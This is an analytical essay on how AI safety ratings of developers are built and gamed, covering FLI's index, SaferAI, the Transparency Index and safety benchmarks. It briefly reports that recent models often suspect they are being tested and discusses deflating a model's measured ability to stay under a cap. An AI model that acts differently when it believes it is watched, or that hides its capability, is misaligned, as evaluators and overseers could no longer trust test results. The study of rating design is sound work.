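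The first edition, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), explicitly penalized companies that did not engage with its survey by deducting "one grade step" in the domain then called Transparency & Communications. Only xAI and Z.ai, then named Zhipu AI, gave substantial answers. They scored 2.23 and 2.17 in that domain, ahead of Anthropic's 1.63. FLI does not define a grade step, but its use of the phrase elsewhere suggests a whole letter. If so, not answering the survey would have lowered xAI's overall score from 0.75 to 0.58, and its grade from a D- to an F.

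xAI's answers were often unflattering. Asked about a safety team, its respondent wrote that the company did not have one yet but was starting interviews. The company answered "No" to many other questions and scored zero for Risk Assessment. It had become more open without becoming safer, and the domain grade reflected that reasonably well. The total did not, since Transparency & Communications supplied half of xAI's 0.75 points. The survey was not the only reason for that, because reviewers also praised xAI for supporting a Californian safety bill.

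In 2026 FLI described no fixed penalty and left the matter to the reviewers, who seem to have given little credit for either indicator. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive endorsed the superintelligence statement, which no other company's leadership did. It received a D for Information Sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. If the reviewers had weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would have made up a thirtieth of the total, or about 0.13 points on a four-point scale.

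Even allowing for that drawback, the endorsement indicator is harder to defend than the survey. FLI argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, especially when it comes from the company's leaders. But a company can sign and carry on as before, and one that opposes a ban may still test its models carefully. FLI also counts staff signatures, and found six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. Those are some evidence about the employees but very little about the companies. FLI could report who signed without making it part of a safety grade.

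### Four editions

The second edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in July of that year and the third in December.

| | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
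| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Scores from different editions are not strictly comparable, because FLI changed the indicators and the panel. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, and the company's own actions seem unlikely to explain both changes. Changes of a few hundredths, like those of the top three companies in 2026, are even weaker evidence that a company acted differently.

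Changes in rank can also mislead. FLI lists Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place among its main findings. Meta's score improved, but its old score of 1.10 would also have placed fourth in 2026, because xAI and Z.ai had both dropped below it.

FLI's advice and the companies' later actions often match, which makes it tempting to credit the Index.

| What changed | What FLI had asked for | Other likely reasons |
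|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, then Anthropic and Google DeepMind, answered the survey in 2025 | Answers, with a penalty for silence in 2024 | None obvious |
| Meta answered it in 2026 | The same, in December 2025 | New leadership of its AI work |
| Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy by mid-2026 | Publication, in July 2025 | It had rewritten its wider safety policy in February 2026 |
| xAI had published a full safety framework by late 2025 | A stronger version of its draft, in July 2025 | It had promised one at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 |
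| OpenAI endorsed an Illinois safety bill in 2026 | Less lobbying against state safety laws, in December 2025 | It wanted a common baseline among the states |
| Five companies expanded their frameworks by 2026 | Clearer and firmer frameworks, in several editions | Legal deadlines in the United States and the EU |

Only the survey answers are clearly a response to the Index, since the survey has no other purpose. OpenAI had refused to take part in 2024. Anthropic may also have released its policy in response to the Index, because FLI reported in December 2025 that the company had promised to release it soon. But Anthropic's survey answer attributes the new version to changes in its own safety policy and does not mention the Index. FLI itself links the fuller frameworks to the approaching legal deadlines.

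Companies also ignored a lot of FLI's advice. Z.ai had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and FLI reminded it in both 2025 editions, but by June 2026 neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek had published one. Google DeepMind and Meta have not published their full whistleblowing policies. Meta filled in the survey, as FLI had suggested, but did not follow its advice to sign the EU code, which would have brought real obligations. A company looking for easy points would be expected to do the same, but Meta may have had unrelated objections to the code, and it also improved in other domains. The rise in its Information Sharing grade from D- to D+ accounts for roughly 0.1 of its 0.22-point gain.

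xAI went the other way. It had answered the survey in every earlier edition and did not in 2026, when its score fell by 0.52. Its Information Sharing grade dropped from C to D, which explains about a third of the fall. Its governance grade dropped from D to F, and missing answers may have contributed to that, since the survey is largely about whistleblowing. The rest has other causes. Reviewers found large gaps in its tests for dangerous abilities, for example.

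Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). He said more than half of the companies had answered it, after showing almost no interest at first. Two of six answered in 2024, five of eight in December 2025, and five of nine in 2026, a slightly smaller share than the year before. Tegmark is well placed to hear about such discussions, but he is also describing the success of his own project.

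### Longer frameworks and weaker promises

FLI's reviewers found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to stop development if their models approached specified dangers. In February, Anthropic replaced its binding promise with recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following them alone. Under its framework, OpenAI can adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

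The grades for Safety Frameworks show almost no trace of this.

| | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | D+ | C- |

Anthropic and Meta both received their best grades yet in the edition that criticised Anthropic's retreat. Only Google DeepMind's grade fell. The reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews, and Meta's for its analysis of how attacks might happen. If a framework improves in most respects but loses its most important promise, reviewers who weigh everything together may fairly conclude that it is better overall, but someone who sees only the grade will not learn that the promise has gone. This is another case of compensation, which here happens in a reviewer's judgement rather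 than in a formula.

The choice of indicators may have made it easier to overlook. In 2024, FLI had one indicator for "conditional pauses" and another for whether companies kept their public commitments. By July 2025 FLI had dropped both, and the Safety Frameworks domain had four broad indicators instead, based on work by the non-profit SaferAI. A separate mark for pause commitments would have fallen in 2026 for all four companies. FLI also had an indicator for military work in 2024, dropped it in 2025 and brought it back in 2026, by which time the four companies had reversed their earlier bans.

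None of this is evidence of gaming. The companies had legal reasons to write fuller frameworks and commercial reasons to avoid stopping alone, and nothing suggests that they lengthened the documents to protect a grade. FLI put its finding about the retreat near the top of its report, and Axios made it the headline, so in this case the written commentary reached the public along with the score.

### How easy the grades would be to game

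The Index has no fixed weights, so a company that wanted to game it would have to guess what the reviewers care about, whereas a university could work out how much each indicator counted toward its U.S. News ranking. Reviewers can also ignore empty gestures. Mistral has signed both the EU code and the Seoul commitments, but it got an F for Safety Frameworks because it had published none, and a D- for Information Sharing.

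Discretion makes the grades less consistent, though, because a company's grade can depend on who reads its evidence. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral disclose almost nothing about whistleblowing. Some reviewers concluded that there was little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies.

FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which makes it harder for a company to put pressure on whoever marked it down. The contributors to *Doing Business* did not always have that protection. FLI does publish the names of all seven reviewers, so a company could still try to influence the whole panel. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from seeing how much the reviewers disagreed, or whether one harsh or generous reviewer changed the result.

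Reviewers are also supposed to apply absolute standards instead of comparing companies with one another. A company's score therefore doesn't rise when a rival fails, and the whole industry can score badly at once, as it does in Existential Safety. But reviewers need to apply absolute standards the same way each time, and the swings in DeepSeek's grades are a reason to doubt that they do.

However, companies know most of the questions in advance. To let readers follow changes over time, FLI carried 35 indicators over from December 2025 to July 2026, added only those on serious incidents and military use, and kept the survey largely the same. The drawback is that a company can use the evidence, grading scales and recommendations from one edition to prepare for the next.

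The index's greatest weakness is that FLI cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. In the grading sheets, for example, Anthropic and Meta say they had "substantially implemented" their safety frameworks, while those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are described as still in progress. This may all be accurate, but a company that applied a stricter meaning of "implemented" would look worse than one that applied a looser meaning, and reviewers could not tell the difference. Publishing the answers offers some protection, because employees can read them and object.

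Sanghavi and Chen could check nursing homes' reports against hospital bills, but the public has no second record of most of what happens inside an AI company. So nobody can say how much misreporting the Index contains, and the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there is none.

### The case for a public grade, and the replies

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) main argument for publishing grades is that they tell the public where the companies stand. Tegmark says on FLI's page for the *AI Safety Index* (2024) that he wanted to provide "a clear picture". Yoshua Bengio, one of the reviewers that year, argued in an FLI press release that such an index helps hold companies to their promises and encourages competitors to copy the best of them. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), written for FLI, describes the advice as a way to improve both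 safety practices and the resulting scores, which is fair as long as the two improve together.

FLI acknowledges many limits of its method. It relies mainly on public information, so it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or merely discloses little. The index may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. FLI says that benchmark results probably understate the true extent of harm. In July 2025, it warned that several indicators reward voluntary self-governance, which is less common among Chinese companies because they are already subject to binding rules on AI. FLI now gives reviewers a summary of those rules for each relevant domain.

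Most companies have said little in public. After the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models became more capable, according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Neither company disputed a particular grade in its reply. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that six others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, did not immediately respond.

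Mistral gave a more substantial answer in 2026, telling Axios that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. Mistral said that those customers can add whatever safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. It also warned against letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

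Mistral has a point about some indicators. One is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the model. In 2024, FLI's reviewers criticised Meta for releasing its models this way, though they accepted that openness might help prevent a concentration of power. But Mistral could publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases models. It has published neither, and those gaps account for much of its result.

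Axios also reports that FLI has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Both facts could affect which indicators FLI chooses and how strictly the panel grades. FLI has no obvious reason to flatter the companies, so the likely bias is in the opposite direction from the World Bank's. It would lower all the grades more than it would change their order, except where a company openly rejects the panel's view of the risks, as Mistral does.

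eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use, which matters to buyers. Only the Current Harms domain deals mainly with safety in use, and it makes up a sixth of the total. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a C- in that domain and Meta received a D-, although Meta ranks above them overall.

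## Other ratings of AI developers and their models

A developer that dislikes its grade from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) can look for a more favorable rating elsewhere. SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, scores the safety frameworks that developers publish. A team led from Stanford University scores how much developers disclose. Until September 2025, the website AI Lab Watch scored what developers were doing about catastrophic risk. Other scores come from tests of the models themselves.

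### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI on 65 criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for meeting the highest standard, with five steps in between. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total, and have different weights within each group.

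| | Identifying risks | Analysing them | Treating them | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
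| *Median of all twelve* | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| *Best mark on every criterion* | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

These scores predate SaferAI's July 2026 update, and Anthropic's is for the version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026. There are large differences in the component scores that the totals don't show. xAI scored only 5% for treating risks, which covers safeguards, but tied with NVIDIA overall because it did better at identifying and analysing risks.

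The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had published on each criterion. Governance offers the most room for improvement. A typical company that raised its governance score from 20% to 75% would raise its total by about 14 points, from 18% to 32%, nearly matching OpenAI. It could copy all the wording it needed from its competitors' documents. SaferAI wants companies to borrow from each other in this way, and a company that then appointed a risk officer and followed its auditors' advice might well become safer, but it would get the same score as one that only borrowed the wording.

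Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could set a danger threshold too high to catch anything and still get credit for having one. The researchers also take companies' promises at face value. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing its test results, but xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on them.

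SaferAI gives lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", so a company could raise its score by changing a few verbs in its framework. A California law, SB 53, makes empty promises riskier by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. But the law also gives a company that doubts it can keep a promise a reason to stay vague and accept the lower mark.

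A company can avoid a low score by publishing nothing. Cohere published a framework and came last. Mistral and five other companies promised frameworks in Seoul but never published them, so they do not appear in the table.

SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Even without favouritism, a company that takes a rater's advice on a document should do well on that rater's criteria. SaferAI discloses the connection and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores, so anyone can check whether G42 deserved its rank. The World Bank and QS made their scores harder for outsiders to check.

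MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that Meta's SaferAI rating had risen from 14% to 22% in a year. The rise reflects more than changes in how Meta manages risk, because SaferAI also changed its method in between. It first assessed everything a company published, including research papers, and then narrowed the assessment to frameworks. Its earlier ratings also used a different scale. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which introduced them, describes grades out of 5, with anything above 4 counting as strong.

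### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch on his own. He listed actions that developers could take to make AI safer, looked for public evidence that each developer was taking them, and weighted each action by how important he thought it was. For planning in case dangerous abilities arrive soon, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek 0%. No company scored above 5% for preparing to protect its models from the most capable state hackers.

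In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He held both sides of the argument that statistical agencies have about whether to publish a total.

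Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. Companies can no longer change their scores, so they have no reason to game the site, but anyone can still quote the old scores.

### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model that companies use to build many different products. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT have scored the developers of these models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its sources of training data or the energy it used. Each "yes" is worth one point. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states that the project aims to encourage developers to share more information.

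| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Source of the information | The team's own search | Reports by all 14 companies | Reports by 7 companies, the team's search for 6 |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 revised, 55 new |

Much of the 21-point rise in 2024 came from a change in who supplied the information. In the first edition, companies got points only for what the team could find, whereas in the second they reported to the team directly. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. The team published the companies' reports, so the higher scores also reflected an increase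 in public information.

Much of the apparent drop in openness in 2025 came from a change in which companies the team scored. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell only 6 points, from 55 to 49. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

The nine also faced stricter questions. In 2024 a company could get a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Even so, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies really had become more secretive. AI21 Labs stopped saying how much data it had trained its model on, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

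Wan and colleagues link such changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their training data, and many treat their use of computing power as a trade secret. Among the large American developers, IBM scored 95, xAI scored 14, and the rest scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a high one.

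The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. A company can reveal things the team could never have found, and companies that refuse to write a report may be more secretive anyway. To separate the two, they looked at six indicators that depend on something a company has already made public, such as its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in total scores, which suggests that supplying the information mattered a great deal, though six indicators and thirteen companies provide limited evidence.

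The team sent each company its provisional scores, and the discussions that followed raised the average by almost 10 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. Scores also depended on how thoroughly the team searched. When it had an AI agent repeat the search for the six companies without reports, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company.

None of this is necessarily gaming, because publishing useful information is the quality a transparency index is meant to measure. In most safety ratings, a published document is only a sign of the quality that matters. IBM formatted nearly all of its answers like the examples the team had supplied, but it also disclosed six things that no other company did. A company can still earn some points with little effort, since for some indicators it gets credit for saying that it does not have the information and naming the supplier that does.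 The larger risk is that readers will mistake a score for openness for a score for safety, when a company could be entirely open about a dangerous model.

### Choosing which rating to quote

SaferAI, the Stanford team and FLI all published scores in December 2025. Five companies appear in all three.

| | FLI (out of 4.3) | SaferAI | Transparency Index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 46 (1st) |
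| OpenAI | 2.31 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 35 (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 41 (2nd) |
| xAI | 1.17 (4th) | 16% (5th) | 14 (5th) |
| Meta | 1.10 (5th) | 21% (3rd) | 31 (4th) |

Anthropic ranks first in every rating, but the order of the other companies varies. Google DeepMind could truthfully advertise second place for transparency, and Meta could advertise third place for its safety framework without mentioning that FLI put it last of the five. AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of the companies' work, disagreed even more sharply with SaferAI, giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes possible disasters in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

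Disagreement between raters limits the damage from gaming, because a company that learns to please one rater may gain nothing from the others. But it also weakens the pressure to improve, because a company with several scores can publicise the best one.

Agreement between raters is weaker evidence when they use the same criteria. MLex reported in July 2025 that "two monitoring bodies", SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had found companies' risk management inadequate. A grading sheet from FLI that month (Future of Life Institute, 2025) scored companies' risk governance with SaferAI's criteria. Any gap in those criteria would therefore have affected both raters' findings.

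The ratings still overlap. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that, for its 2026 edition, SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence on safety frameworks, although FLI's reviewers chose the grades. FLI also used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research and added newer work itself. FLI's results for current harms include two sets of tests from the Stanford centre that runs the Transparency Index. A company that rewrites its safety framework to satisfy SaferAI can therefore also expect a better grade from FLI. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's reasoning, this overlap makes gaming more worthwhile, because one piece of work improves two scores.

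### Averaging safety tests

The two Stanford test collections are HELM Safety, which covers topics including harmful behaviour and fairness, and AIR-Bench, which is based on government rules and company policies. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a similar dashboard. Its tests cover areas such as resistance to misuse, appropriate refusals and honesty under pressure. In tests like these, every model gets the same prompts and the testers score its answers.

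The simplest way to combine several test scores is to average them. The hypothetical model below starts with an average of 70, and its developer can make one of three changes.

| Test | Start | Train on the test's own prompts | Build a more capable model | Improve resistance to new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous requests | 80 | 100 | 80 | 84 |
| Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
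| Avoids popular misconceptions | 60 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Stays honest under pressure | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Average** | **70** | **75** | **75** | **71** |

Training on the test's own prompts adds 5 points, but the model may still be as easy to misuse with reworded requests. Making the model more capable also adds 5 points, because it then knows more facts. The change that would improve safety most adds only 1 point, because most of the attacks in the test are old ones that the model could already resist.

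Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has trained a model on the test questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The overlap can be accidental, since developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many test questions appear.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gave dozens of models a general capability score and calculated how closely their results on various safety tests followed it. Results on many of the tests followed it closely, so a developer could present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe because they also know more about weapons.

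The models in that study are long out of date, but the question matters more now. In 2024 the main worry was that developers would take credit for safety work they had not done. By 2026 developers were restricting some models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, because of what the models could do. If a safety average rises with general ability, the models that could do the most harm may get some of the best scores. This depends on the tests, however, and a model's resistance to misuse may not improve with its knowledge. FLI found that Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks, while Mistral did poorly. Finding out what a particular average measures today would require repeating the 2024 comparison with current models and tests.

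The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that recent models also often suspect they are being tested. Good behaviour on a test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

### Submitting the best of many versions

Developers can also raise a score by choosing what to submit. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena ranks models by these votes and does not measure safety, but the same tactic would work on a safety test.

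*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead on Arena's scale should beat its rival in about 64% of contests. The researchers also submitted several versions of models to Arena itself and found that repeated entries could raise the best score even when the models were identical.

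Submitting several identical models raises the highest score because every score includes some luck. Suppose a company submits ten equally good versions, and chance shifts each score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. The company can publish only that score without saying anything false, even though its model has not improved. When the versions do differ in quality, keeping the best is good engineering and part of the gain is real, but the comparison is still unfair to a rival that could submit only one version.

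If a safety test's prompts are public, developers need no special arrangement to run it on every version of a model they are considering and release the one with the highest score. They may do this for a good reason, such as avoiding the version that fails the most safety tests. The published score will still tend to be higher than the score the model would get on new questions of the same kind.

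A developer's score also depends on which of its models is assessed. For the 2025 Transparency Index, each company that submitted a report chose its flagship model in consultation with the team. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 partly because the team assessed a downloadable model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. A German benchmark for the public sector, *MÖVE* (2026), scores individual models on their documentation. Downloadable models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all got 31 points out of 42, or 74%. OpenAI got 35 out of 100 in the Transparency Index, which assessed its closed o3 model. The two ratings use different criteria, but OpenAI could quote the higher figure in a sales pitch even if the customer was buying the closed model.

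FLI used Arena's ranking, along with other evidence, to decide which companies to grade in its 2026 safety index.

### What depends on the scores

Companies have more reason to game a rating when money, customers or legal obligations depend on it. So far, the clearest consequence of these ratings has been publicity. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered SaferAI's ratings for a general audience, and Axios covered FLI's. Bad publicity can matter to a company trying to recruit researchers or win over regulators.

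Business customers are beginning to see the ratings too. eWeek told its readers that FLI's latest grades raised questions about how AI suppliers manage themselves. *MÖVE* assesses models specifically for public bodies. A benchmark designed for such customers could influence large contracts, though its existence does not show that any authority has refused to buy a model because of its score.

There is little public evidence that investors or insurers set their terms according to any of these scores. SaferAI says that investors could use its assessments to judge their exposure to AI risks, and that companies building products on a model could use them to judge the liabilities they might inherit. Insurers would have similar reasons to be interested.

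Lawmakers have mostly used the raters' ideas rather than their total scores. Wan and colleagues say that the first Transparency Index influenced the disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. The team then matched some of its 2025 indicators to the EU's template for describing training data. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the same kind of framework that SaferAI scores, so the law may do more than the ratings to raise developers' scores from SaferAI and FLI.

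Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier case where public assessment seems to have led to real improvement. Researchers showed in 2018 that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii worked much better for some groups of people than for others. A retest a year later found that all three had narrowed the gap considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not included, had gaps about as large as the original three had started with. The publicity therefore likely helped, though the three companies could have worked mainly on the kinds of photograph they expected in the next test.

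### A limit on AI based on one number

A proposal from OpenAI would attach much greater consequences to a single measurement. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that developers agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

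Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability p that it gave to each piece that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a 1 in 4 chance has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity. A developer close to the limit would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas developers usually game tests to make their models look good.

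It can be easy to raise a model's perplexity without changing its answers much. If a developer halves the probability the model gives to every word and spreads the other half thinly over the whole vocabulary, its perplexity almost doubles. But the most likely word usually stays the same, so a user who always takes that word gets nearly the same answers as before. Testers with full access to the model could probably detect this crude trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

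Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also warned that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could build a more powerful system within the limit without gaming the measure. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would have to observe the same limit, so Kaplan is not neutral, but he published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea.

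## Ways of scoring that are harder to game

Perplexity would be easy to game partly because a developer would have to change only one measurement. Raters who use many indicators can combine them by a different rule, give less weight to the ones that companies can distort, keep part of the method secret, or have someone check the evidence. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed, though, that a new formula cannot help if gaming takes too little effort compared with real improvement.

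### Making low scores count for more

With a weighted average, a good result makes up for a bad one at a fixed rate. With a geometric mean, this gets harder as the bad result gets worse. The rater multiplies the k indicators together and takes the kth root:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₖ)^(1/k)

If a total is the geometric mean of its indicators, a zero on any indicator makes the total zero. The United Nations adopted this method for its Human Development Index in 2010, partly so that high incomes could no longer fully make up for poor health. A stricter rule sets the total equal to the lowest indicator score.

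In the earlier four-indicator example, the company scored 40 on each indicator. Raising a score by ten points took one unit of effort for the published policy, one for survey answers, two for test results and eight for working safeguards. With twelve units, the company could raise either the policy and survey scores to 100 each or all four scores to 50.

| Rule | Start | 12 units on policy and survey | 12 units on all four |
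|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 40 | 63.2 | 50 |
| Lowest score | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Only the lowest-score rule gives this company a reason to work on its safeguards, because it cannot reach 50 any other way. Under the geometric mean, the company still gains more for the same effort by working on its policy. A few extra points on a low indicator raise the mean more than they would on a high one, but raising the safeguards score takes eight times as much effort as raising the policy score. Safeguards become the better choice only when the policy score is more than eight times the safeguards score, such as 80 against 9.

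The lowest-score rule works here because the safeguards are hard to fake. If the company could fake them at one unit per ten points, it could raise all four indicators to 50 with five units instead of twelve, without making anyone safer. Under this rule, only improving the worst indicator raises the score, and reviewers' errors are magnified. Suppose a company deserves 2.0 in each of six domains, and the reviewers' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its lowest grade will average about 1.6 and will vary from panel to panel about 1.6 times as much as its average grade would.

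The next table applies all three rules to the domain grades in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

| Company | Published total | Average of letters | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
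| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The averages differ from the published totals because FLI rounds each domain score down to a letter grade. Six of the nine companies have an F in Existential Safety, so the geometric mean and the lowest-score rule both give them zero. Meta therefore gets the same score as Mistral, even though Mistral has not published a safety framework, and none of the six could raise its total without first raising its Existential Safety grade above an F.

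FLI could soften this by using the unrounded scores, since an F covers anything below 0.7. But a geometric mean is very sensitive to small differences near zero. If a company's score for Existential Safety went from 0.1 to 0.3, perhaps because one reviewer was replaced, its overall score would rise by 20%.

The geometric mean would improve the incentives for the leading companies. Under averaging, Anthropic gains about 0.12 from raising its score in any domain by 0.7. Under the geometric mean, the same improvement would gain it 0.08 in Information Sharing, where it has a B+, and 0.18 in Existential Safety, where it has a D+. Progress on the harder domain would then be rewarded about twice as much, but research on controlling advanced AI probably takes far more than twice the effort of extra disclosure.

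A cap would preserve the differences between the lowest-ranked companies. FLI could average the domains as it does now, but let no company's total exceed its lowest domain grade by more than one full letter. Nursing-home ratings already have a similar limit, since a home with one star for inspections cannot get more than two overall. A one-letter cap would lower Anthropic's total from 2.66 to 2.3, Meta's from 1.32 to 1.0, and Google DeepMind's by 0.01. The other six totals would not change. A company with five As and a zero for Existential Safety would get 1.0 instead of 3.33. Below the cap, companies could still offset bad grades with good ones.

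### Giving less weight to what companies can distort

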